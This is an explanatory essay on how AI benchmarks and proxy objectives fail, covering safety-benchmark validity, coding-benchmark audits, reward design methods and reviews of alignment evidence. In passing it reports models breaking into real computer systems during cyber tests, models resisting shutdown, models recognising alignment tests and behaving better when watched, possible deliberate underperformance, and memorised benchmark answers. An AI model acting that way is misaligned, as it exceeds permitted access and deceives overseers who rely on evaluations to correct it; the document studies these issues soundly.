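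Of the definitions that benchmark makers gave, 47.8% were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, means different things to different people. That leaves only about 41% of all the benchmarks with a definition that most researchers would accept.

Many definitions also covered several abilities. A test of "agentic capabilities", for instance, might combine understanding what the user wants with producing output in the right format. A model that scores 70% on both would have the same average as one that scores 40% on the first and 100% on the second, but users would find the two models very different.

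Questions taken from readily available data may cover too narrow a range, and models may already have seen them in training.

The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes papers that only argued that their tasks resembled real ones. About a third compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, and slightly fewer with a more realistic setting. But a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never checked. The experts also had to use judgement, and when two of them reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

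Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, conclude from the review that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading because they lack validity evidence. This goes beyond the review, which didn't measure how misleading any particular score was. Their claim that researchers design systems to compete on prominent benchmarks is easier to accept. A poorly defined benchmark can therefore influence what people build as well as what they believe.

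### Fifty-three models on fifty-six benchmarks

A more direct check is to see which benchmarks agree with each other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. Seventeen covered four capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge. The other 39 covered seven safety topics, such as bias, ethics and refusing harmful requests.

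The main analysis excludes eight benchmarks. On four of them, the best model barely beat the typical one, and on the other four, scores depended heavily on the format of the answers. In one of the latter, bAbI, models were instructed to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers, such as "west north". A model that followed the instruction would get those questions wrong, and 47 of the 53 models failed all 52.

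For the remaining benchmarks, Desai and colleagues calculated how similarly each pair ranked the models. The Spearman correlation for *n* models is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. Suppose one honesty test ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 0.8. If a third test ranks them 5, 3, 1, 4, 2, its correlation with the first is −0.5, and a developer choosing the most honest model would get opposite advice from the two tests.

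Capability benchmarks with the same label consistently ranked the models similarly, but safety benchmarks often did not. Among tests of refusal, bias and recognition of unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero.

Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers. They assumed that each model has an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *b*, and that

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

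For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula twice, once with a single ability per model and once with two, one for each benchmark. They then used both versions to predict answers they had held back. If the two benchmarks measure the same thing, separate abilities should hardly improve the predictions.

They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The table shows how much using separate abilities raised the AUC.

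| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC |
|---|---|
| Same capability | 0.012 |
| Same safety topic | 0.032 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| Ethics and any capability | 0.012 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

All the gains are small, so the comparisons between them matter most. Safety benchmarks that share a label differ from one another more than capability benchmarks that share a label do. A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark are about as alike as two reasoning benchmarks, which suggests that reasoning and knowledge scores are less distinct than their names imply. Ethics benchmarks also behave much like capability benchmarks.

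The last row is a useful check on the method, which correctly separated over-refusal from the refusal of harmful requests. Over-refusal benchmarks count how often a model refuses harmless requests, and models that do well at refusing harmful requests tend to do badly on them.

### A bias test that tracks reasoning

The bias benchmark BBQ asks about ambiguous social situations. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose who is strong. The correct choice is that the question can't be answered. A model that assumes men are stronger would choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly.

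To see which explanation fits better, Desai and colleagues compared how strongly BBQ correlates, on average, with reasoning benchmarks and with other bias benchmarks, ignoring whether each correlation was positive or negative. The average correlation with reasoning was higher by 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.23. They used BBQ's accuracy score, which companies report more often than its separate bias score and which is often the only bias result they publish with a new model. A rising score could therefore mean that the new model reasons better but is about as biased as before.

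In DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, a model predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year from details that include race and gender. The model loses points if its predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of real inequalities may predict larger differences and so score worse, which could explain why scores on this benchmark are more closely related to knowledge than to scores on other bias benchmarks.

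How a benchmark is scored can also matter more than its subject. In a statistical comparison of all three scoring formats, a shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject. Benchmarks scored by an AI judge resembled each other particularly closely. A model whose style appeals to the judge may gain on all of them, much as the system's approval rate rose when it adopted its judge's vocabulary.

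Some of these patterns may have innocent explanations. Bias tests may disagree because "bias" covers several separate problems. Doctors assess newborns with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs that needn't go together, and they don't regard that as a flaw. Capability tests may agree because some models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, height and vocabulary would be strongly correlated among children aged 4 to 16, though they are clearly different things. The models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, so they may have underestimated how distinct reasoning and knowledge are.

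Their results held for models released both before and after October 2024. But correlations wouldn't expose a problem that affected every test of a given kind of behaviour equally. In one project listed in METR's *Notes*, researchers compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of capability and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the situation looks fake. If models behave better when they recognise an alignment test, several such tests could give consistent results that don't reflect how the models behave in ordinary use.

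### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Coding benchmarks are easier to check, because software projects already have people who judge code. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI agent receives a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the code as it was at the time, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. In the real project, a *maintainer* (someone responsible for the code) would also decide whether to *merge* the change (add it to the project).

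METR first looked at this gap in its 2025 *Research Update*, in which an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. The agent's changes passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff examined 15 of the changes and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting. Staff estimated that fixing those four would take an average of 26 minutes each, compared with 1.3 hours to do a typical task from scratch, so the agent's unfinished work may still have had some value.

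That study was small, and METR's own staff made the judgements. In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each change, and they could accept it or send it back with a reason.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with their own past decisions. To allow for this, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

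Suppose an agent attempts 100 problems. Its changes pass the automatic tests on 60, and maintainers accept 34, a gap of 26 percentage points. But if maintainers would accept only 68 of 100 changes that were good enough for the real project, the agent's adjusted acceptance rate is 34/68, or 50%, and the gap is 10 points.

Across the five models, the average gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 points after. In METR's summary, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

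METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the adjustment itself. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. By a rough calculation from METR's averages, a rate of 55% would still leave a gap of about 16 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on the exact figure. Maintainers might also have recognised some of the human changes, which would make the 68% too high and the adjusted gap too large.

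### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests:

- The change didn't properly solve the problem or contained bugs.
- It broke other parts of the project.
- The code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

The first two of these are failures of what the tests were supposed to check, and only the last is about qualities that tests rarely cover. The mix of these failures also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its test-passing changes didn't work properly. Claude Opus 4 had hardly any more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about code quality. The test score and the acceptance rate can therefore give different impressions of how much a new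 model has improved.

METR also found that acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. This is weak evidence, because the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error, when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release. Another measure of the gap is the length of task, based on how long people take, that a model can complete half the time. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, this length for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 50 minutes by the automatic tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. Both estimates are unstable, because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

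METR qualifies its results. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might fix many of the problems with style. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, although METR told them that the changes had passed tests. They also ignored the agents' failure to write tests of their own. No model in the study was newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

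Results can look much better when people are involved. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 changes that developers had produced with the help of Claude Code, a coding agent, and submitted to 157 open-source projects. Maintainers eventually merged about 84% of them. These developers chose what to submit and could improve it along the way, so this figure measures the results of an agent with a person in charge and doesn't contradict the lower figure for an agent working alone.

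### Tests that are too strict or too lax

The automatic tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that the model o3 couldn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in the tests or the description that made them very hard or impossible to solve.

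In one problem, the hidden tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that did not appear in the description. An agent could fix the fault correctly and still fail because it had chosen another name. In another problem, the original developer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

OpenAI's audit found faulty tests more often than METR's study did, partly because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely. The 82 faulty problems it found are about 16% of the whole benchmark. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed rejected changes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had failed valid work. That sample was small, and a faulty test only changes the result if the agent's code was otherwise good.

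OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some problems or their original solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had considered almost impossible. On one, it recalled the name of a setting from the project's release notes. The tests required that name, but the problem description didn't clearly ask for it. Success on a problem like that is evidence of what the model has read, but weak evidence of how well it programs.

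OpenAI therefore stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, while a team of engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

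Overly strict tests, missing requirements, and misleading descriptions make models look worse than they are. Tests that check too little make them look better, because incomplete work can pass. The engineers saw this last fault as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

These errors don't simply cancel out. Suppose strict tests reject one in six correct solutions, and lax tests accept one in four incorrect ones. The scores would then be as follows:

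| Tasks the model really solves | Correct solutions that pass | Incorrect solutions that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 17.5% | 42.5% |
| 60% | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| 90% | 75% | 2.5% | 77.5% |

The middle model gets the right score by luck. The benchmark overstates the weakest model's ability and understates the strongest's, so a real improvement of 60 points appears as 35. The models would still be in the right order, so a flawed benchmark can be good enough for ranking models but poor for estimating how much work a model can do.

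According to OpenAI's figures, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least 10 points of the latest score must come from broken tasks. Lax tests were the main fault in only 9.4% of tasks, so models probably passed some of the other broken ones by guessing what the tests required or by remembering the original solution.

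### Newer models and stricter standards

By mid-November 2026, METR hadn't listed a repetition of its maintainer study with newer models. The closest substitute comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote, spending more than 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also listed their criteria for merging a change. A change that fails any essential criterion gets zero, and otherwise its score depends on how many of the listed criteria it meets.

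One task was to create a function that prints warnings and to use it throughout a program. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text either way. If someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, though, only the first line of this warning would go there. An ordinary test of the output wouldn't catch this, but the maintainer considered it a reason to reject the change.

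The task writers checked the scoring by trying to pass with deliberately bad solutions, then writing good solutions that differed from their own to make sure these passed. Lu and colleagues report that the rate of wrongly accepted solutions was 81% lower than on SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* adds that a revised version gives a score of zero to agents that look up the solution online.

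In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter requirements, and compared six models on both versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

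All six models score within 8 points of each other on the older version, but their scores span nearly 22 points on the newer one, where SWE-2 drops from third place to last. The harder test revealed differences that the older one did not show, much as distorted photographs revealed differences between retrained copies of one image classifier that had performed alike on ordinary photographs.

These results show that current models still fall short of what maintainers want on difficult tasks. They don't show whether METR's gap has narrowed, because Cognition deliberately chose hard tasks, and a low score could mean either that code failed the tests or that it passed them and failed for other reasons. Cognition also has a commercial interest in coding agents, though other companies' models score highest on its benchmark.

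### Is a merged change a good change?

The maintainer's decision, treated as the standard in all of this, is also only a measure. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at changes that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, 18 produced the required improvement on the main task, while nine made no significant difference or slowed the software down. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with these changes also passed on the original, slow code, so they could not show whether the change had made it faster.

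Cronbach and Meehl warned in 1955 that the judgment used to check a test may be no more valid than the test itself. In their example, researchers compare a test of "compulsive rigidity" with a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist finds one patient fairly easy-going but rates him as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Similarly, when a maintainer rejects a code change because of a habit of style, that judgment may be no more valid than a test score. METR also notes that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write more of the code.

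A measure can become better than the standard people first used to check it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists developed a theory that explained why. People now trust the thermometer even when a room feels warmer than the reading. They could come to trust an automatic code check in the same way if it predicted which changes would need repairs a year later better than the maintainers who had approved them.

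## How can a system be built and judged when its goal was never fully written down?

Maintainers can recognise a bad change to their software even if they can't list everything that makes a change good. Similarly, for most goals, developers of AI systems can often tell that a system has gone wrong but have no complete objective to train it on. Researchers have suggested several ways to manage without one. A system can treat its stated objective as a clue to the real objective, or people can revise the stated objective as conditions change, optimise it less aggressively, or combine several measures. All of these approaches need some information about the real objective, and they differ mainly in which information they need.

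### Treating the stated reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, building a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and discourages crossing grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never thought of. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that simply maximises the reward will drive through it whenever that is the shortest route.

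In inverse reward design, the robot treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, and interprets it given the places she had in mind when she wrote it. People interpret each other's remarks in much the same way. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

The method assumes that a designer tends to choose a reward that produces good behaviour, by her own true standards, in the training environment. Write *w* for the true value of each feature, such as grass or lava. Write φ for the amount of each feature that the robot would meet in training if it followed the stated reward. The robot's belief about *w* is then

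P(*w* | stated reward) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β *w*·φ) / Z(*w*)

where P(*w*) is what the robot believed beforehand, β reflects how good a designer Alice is, and Z(*w*) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero whichever reward she writes. The value of lava therefore has no effect on either exp(β *w*·φ) or Z(*w*). Alice's reward tells the robot something about grass and nothing about lava.

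The robot still has to choose a route under this uncertainty. Suppose reaching the target adds 20 to its reward and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes four steps, two of them over lava, and a detour over dirt takes eight. The robot assigns equal probability to three possible values for a square of lava.

| Value of a lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −4 | 12 |
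| 0 | 16 | 12 |
| +10 | 36 | 12 |

The direct route is worth 16 on average, so a robot that maximises the average drives into the lava, as the literal robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

They tested this on small simulated maps. In the simplest version, the robot had a lava detector, and the method reliably kept it away from lava. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and instead received 50 numbers for each square, which depended on the terrain. The stated reward came from a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. The robot still avoided the lava, because rewards that penalised lava's unfamiliar readings fitted Alice's choice as well as the one she wrote. The method did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target. The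 classifier labelled some lava squares "target", and the reward formula received only the label.

The same reasoning helps when two measures agree in training but later disagree. In another test, the robot had two sensors that both identified terrain correctly during training. Later, one sensor identified some squares as the target while the other identified them as grass. Alice's reward happened to rely on one of the sensors, but a reward relying on the other would have worked equally well in training, so the robot headed for the square that both sensors identified as the target.

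A cautious robot can miss benefits, since it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops the method in that direction. They also assume that Alice's mistakes are random, whereas real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly. The method works only if the set of rewards that the robot considers includes something close to the true one.

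The method requires information about which rewards the designer was choosing from and how a robot would have behaved in training under each. This information is available for a small map. For a chatbot, whose developers combined several reward signals and vast amounts of text, it is hard to say what the alternatives would be. The robot's inputs must also differ between the new situation and the old ones. If lava gave the same 50 readings as dirt, no interpretation of Alice's reward would help.

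### Revising the proxy

Alice could also correct the reward once she hears about the lava. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose theorems show when optimising a fixed proxy does harm, also work out when repeated correction prevents it. Their method depends on the *sensitivity* of each attribute, which is

(gain in overall value from a little more of it) ÷ (resources that a little more of it uses)

In their content recommender, the overall value is the sum of the four attributes, and the resources used are the sum of their squares. The sensitivity of an attribute at level *s* is therefore 1/(2*s*), so the scarcest attribute is the most worth increasing. In the case that started with 3 each of revenue and engagement quality and 6 each of diversity and well-being, the sensitivities were about 0.17 for the first two and 0.08 for the others, so optimising revenue plus engagement quality raised the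 overall value at first. Once all four attributes reached 5, every sensitivity was 0.1, and no further trade between them could raise it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a person who checks the state of the world at regular intervals and each time either builds a new proxy from the most sensitive attributes or switches the system off. They prove that every round improves overall value until the leading sensitivities are equal, provided that the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time between checks. A wasteful system, such as one that would destroy a lot of diversity for a little revenue, can do damage before the first check. In that case, the best guaranteed result is a gain of zero, from switching it off immediately.

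The result is stronger if the system can also hold every attribute outside the proxy constant. The person then puts the most and least sensitive attributes into the proxy each time, and the process converges on the best possible state. Suppose the recommender starts with 7 of revenue, 5 each of engagement quality and diversity, and 1 of well-being, for a total of 18. The proxy should be revenue plus well-being. The system moves revenue and well-being to 5 each while holding the other two attributes fixed, which raises the total to 20.

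This example also shows the difficulty Neth raises. The designers left well-being out because it was extremely hard to measure, but now they need to know that its value is 1, that it is the most sensitive attribute, and how to reward more of it. They also need to measure diversity to hold it constant. Neth asks why people would use a proxy if they could do all this. The result also relies on compactness, the condition he criticises in their theorem on harm.

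Neth nevertheless accepts the general lesson that changing a proxy over time can prevent some of the harm. The method seems best suited to attributes that are hard but not impossible to measure. A company might be unable to score diversity for every recommendation but able to survey it every few months, which could be enough to show that it had become scarce. OpenAI revised its release checks in roughly this way when it added tests for sycophancy after the GPT-4o update, but the harm had already occurred, and the theorem requires the check to come before it.

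### Optimising less

A less demanding approach, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to stop optimising a proxy before it does much damage. People build the best proxy they can, optimise it while things seem to be getting better, and stop when things start getting worse. Then they try to build a better proxy and begin again. They don't need to measure each attribute or say how good things are, as long as they can tell whether things are getting better or worse.

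The recommender that started at a total of 18 rose to 20 and then began to fall. Someone who noticed the fall when the total was 19.48 would have lost only about half a point from the peak, but a user survey with a margin of error of one point couldn't detect that drop. If the effect on well-being took a year to appear, the total might have fallen to 14.14 by then. A fall that does show up may also have another cause, such as Neth's example of a natural disaster that makes everything worse while the system is doing good.

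Early stopping also assumes that people can stop the system. Neth mentions some evidence that language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of it is role-play. He still thinks it is easier to build a system that lets people switch it off than to construct the best proxy for every state of the world. That seems plausible, but people also have to know when to stop, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments the score that the system was optimising didn't show that quality was falling.

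Another way to optimise less is to choose at random among fairly good options. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as the actions a competent person might take. It ranks these by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. No action can then become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, which gives

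expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under the base distribution

This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has measured. If people's own choices cause a disaster once in a million times, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% will cause one at most once in 100,000.

In Wahi's system with five possible answers, scorer A gave its highest marks to a bad answer with a starting probability of 0.5%, and unlimited selection would return that answer almost every time. A quantilizer picking from the top 10% would return it 5% of the time, a mediocre answer 35% of the time and the best answer 60% of the time. Average quality would be about 0.69, compared with 0.31 before selection. With scorer B, which overrated the worthless answer that made up half of all answers before selection, the same quantilizer would return that answer every time.

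The guarantee therefore depends on how safe the base distribution is. It also weakens with repetition, because a risk of one in 100,000 per decision adds up to about 1% over a thousand decisions. For ambitious projects, the more serious limitation is that the system only does things that were already reasonably likely. If hardly any plan a person might write would cure a disease, most of the top 10% of such plans will fail too. A smaller *q* would help, but it would also loosen the limit on harm.

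### Several measures at once

A developer might also use several proxies and require a system to do well on all of them. Neth notes that people already do this in machine learning, for example by training several reward models. Suppose each of three reward models overrates one answer in a thousand, and the developer counts only the lowest score. If the models' faults are independent, all three will overrate the same answer only about once in a billion. If the models learned from the same raters and picked up the same fault, all three will still overrate one answer in a thousand. Neth similarly objects that a set of proxies can still leave out a feature that nobody can measure.

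*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a systematic way to choose the measures. The designer lists everything a task should achieve and keeps asking why each item matters until reaching the most basic objectives. For a self-driving car, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, and driving safely matters because it prevents collisions. The designer then chooses a measure for each basic objective, such as trip duration in seconds for saving time.

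To remove redundant measures, the designer next draws a diagram of which measures affect which others. The designer can leave out a measure if the reward already covers everything that directly affects it, and an algorithm finds the set with the lowest total cost that covers the whole diagram. Suppose passengers' discomfort depends only on acceleration and the roughness of the road. If each of these costs 1 to measure and a survey of discomfort costs 5, the algorithm selects the two physical measures.

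Finally, the designer gives each measure a weight by answering questions about imaginary trips. Someone who prefers a 20-minute trip for $6 to a 30-minute trip for $2 values a minute saved at more than 40 cents. The algorithm chooses each new question so that either answer will rule out a large part of the remaining range of possible weights. No question repeats an earlier one, so the answers can't contradict each other. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of measures.

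This would help a designer who has forgotten something. But if passengers also dislike a hot car and the diagram leaves temperature out, the algorithm will drop the survey that would have revealed the problem. Shi and Knox also suggest peak acceleration as a measure for collisions, but braking hard to avoid a collision produces high acceleration too. A careless answer to one question could permanently rule out the right weights. When an objective has no measurable stand-in, they recommend breaking it into more concrete parts or considering a different objective. Breaking it up is sensible, but changing the objective to suit the available measures is close to the original problem. Shi and Knox give proofs and algorithms but haven't yet tested the framework on a real task.

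### Can people repair measures fast enough?

All these methods work better if people notice when a measure is failing. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano doubted that they would keep noticing. He contrasts goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime or persuading someone, with the goals people really have, such as preventing crime or helping someone find out what is true. Trial and error works well for easily measured goals, and machine learning makes it far more powerful. He therefore expects these goals to have more and more influence over what happens, and human deliberation to have less.

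Christiano expects that people will, for a while, recognise the problems, improve the proxies and add restrictions. He expects the systems to eventually become too complex for people to correct by reasoning about them, and correction itself to depend on trial and error towards some measurable goal. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

Critics reply that people have always dealt with bad measures, and that customers, courts, journalists and competitors have reasons to expose them. They add that when a measure fails, someone can gain by offering a better one. The economist Robin Hanson argued in response to Christiano that economists have long studied people who hire agents more expert than themselves, and that this research gives little reason to expect the losses to become catastrophic as the agents get smarter.

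Events since 2019 support the critics where failures are easy to see. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic model within days, and it gave up SWE-bench Verified after an audit, though the replacement it recommended was also faulty. Failures that show up only when someone compares a measure with something else, like the hospital algorithm's, have lasted longer.

Anthropic's security incidents are a more direct test, because the company was looking for failures. In July 2026 it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the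 models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It adds that the company had described both tendencies in earlier documents about its models. Anthropic's attempts to correct these known tendencies had therefore not worked.

The first search for incidents was incomplete too. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it covered about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

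This episode partly supports both sides. Anthropic found its mistake, corrected it and published the details, much as the critics would expect. But a person reading one flagged transcript a minute would need more than 75 working years to read them all, so the company relied on an AI system to check AI systems. That is an early form of the dependence Christiano described. He was worried, though, about checkers that pursue a measurable goal of their own, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude did so here.

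This record has a bias that is hard to remove, because people can only list the failing measures that somebody noticed. Even a long list of successful repairs doesn't show what share of failures people caught. Planting faults and counting how many the checkers find would give a better estimate.

### Should alignment have a score?

*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes using planted faults to measure progress in alignment research. Marks complains that researchers who design network architectures can see whether perplexity falls, while alignment researchers often can't tell whether their work is succeeding. As a result, newcomers don't know what to work on, a few prominent people decide what counts as important, and nobody can easily tell which approaches deserve more investment.

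Marks's proposal concerns *alignment auditing*, which means investigating a model for hidden goals or bad habits. Researchers first train a model with a known flaw. They then have AI agents investigate it many times, without telling them what the flaw is, and count how often the agents find it. The researchers can measure how much a tool helps by comparing the agents' success rate with and without it. In early results from Anthropic, the most useful tools were those for examining a model's internal activity and one for searching its training data. Marks suggests that the job of an auditing researcher should be to build tools that raise the agents' success rate.

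The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that bad metrics are worse than no metrics because they mislead people. He thinks important scientific advances change how people think about a subject, so nobody can specify in advance which numbers they will improve. A physicist choosing a score for theories soon after Galileo would not have known which numbers mattered for later progress. Ngo wants junior researchers to understand misalignment better than anyone else, and he expects any score they are given now to be a bad proxy for that understanding. He also thinks some uncertainty about what to work on is appropriate in a field this confusing.

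Marks agrees that a bad metric is worse than none, but he argues that this one could become good and asks for objections to it in particular. Other researchers raised some in the same discussion. Ryan Greenblatt mainly worried that the planted flaws would be unlike the most dangerous real ones, partly because current models are poor at concealing their aims. Fabien Roger expected a given method to find a given flaw either almost always or almost never. If so, an improvement from 50% to 60% would matter less than building a test model on which every existing method fails.

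Marks says the field had only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, which had taken 8 to 12 months of one person's work to build. His team had to use it both to develop the agents and to evaluate them. He also warns that researchers could end up with tools that work only on artificial flaws, so he suggests testing auditors on models whose natural faults were discovered later, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o.

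The risk depends on what people use the score for. The success rate can be useful for comparing two auditing tools even if the test models are somewhat unrealistic, just as a flawed coding benchmark can still rank models correctly. It would need much stronger support as evidence that a new model is safe, because an auditor that found all ten planted flaws might still miss a kind that nobody had thought to plant. The score would also be hard to interpret if models recognised the audit, which is already a problem for Kaplan's comparison of four Claude models.

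### METR's review of a safety argument

A company deciding whether its models are safe enough to use can't wait for an agreed metric. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) combines many kinds of evidence into an argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. The argument has eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Another is that serious misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely. Others concern known problems, misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and whether safeguards would prevent harm.

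The claim about unknown, pervasive misalignment is the closest thing in the report to a measure of alignment, and Anthropic supports it in four ways.

| Evidence | Anthropic's conclusion about such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training designed to produce misalignment | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
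| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

Together these are meant to justify "very unlikely". As with several reward models, combining them supports a stronger conclusion only to the extent that they would fail for different reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could affect both the assessment of the new models and its experience with the old ones.

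In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

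Limited capability can carry this much of the conclusion because a catastrophe of this kind requires a model that is both seriously misaligned and able to do the harm. If there is at most a 1% chance that a model is able, the risk is at most 1%, even if the model is certainly misaligned. If the chance of ability rises to 50%, keeping the risk at 1% requires evidence that such a model has no more than a 2% chance of being seriously misaligned. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

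Capability is also easier to test. Developers can give a model difficult tasks and see where it fails, although it might fail on purpose. To establish that a model is aligned, they need to know how it would behave in situations they can't safely create, including ones where it has a real opportunity to do harm. Both an aligned model and a misaligned one that recognised the test would behave well in it. METR (2026) had already raised this concern in its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, questioning how sensitive the alignment assessment was, given that models can recognise evaluations. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on the models' limited capabilities.

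Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could evaluate the company's argument but not check its data independently. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers say its feedback changed none of their conclusions.

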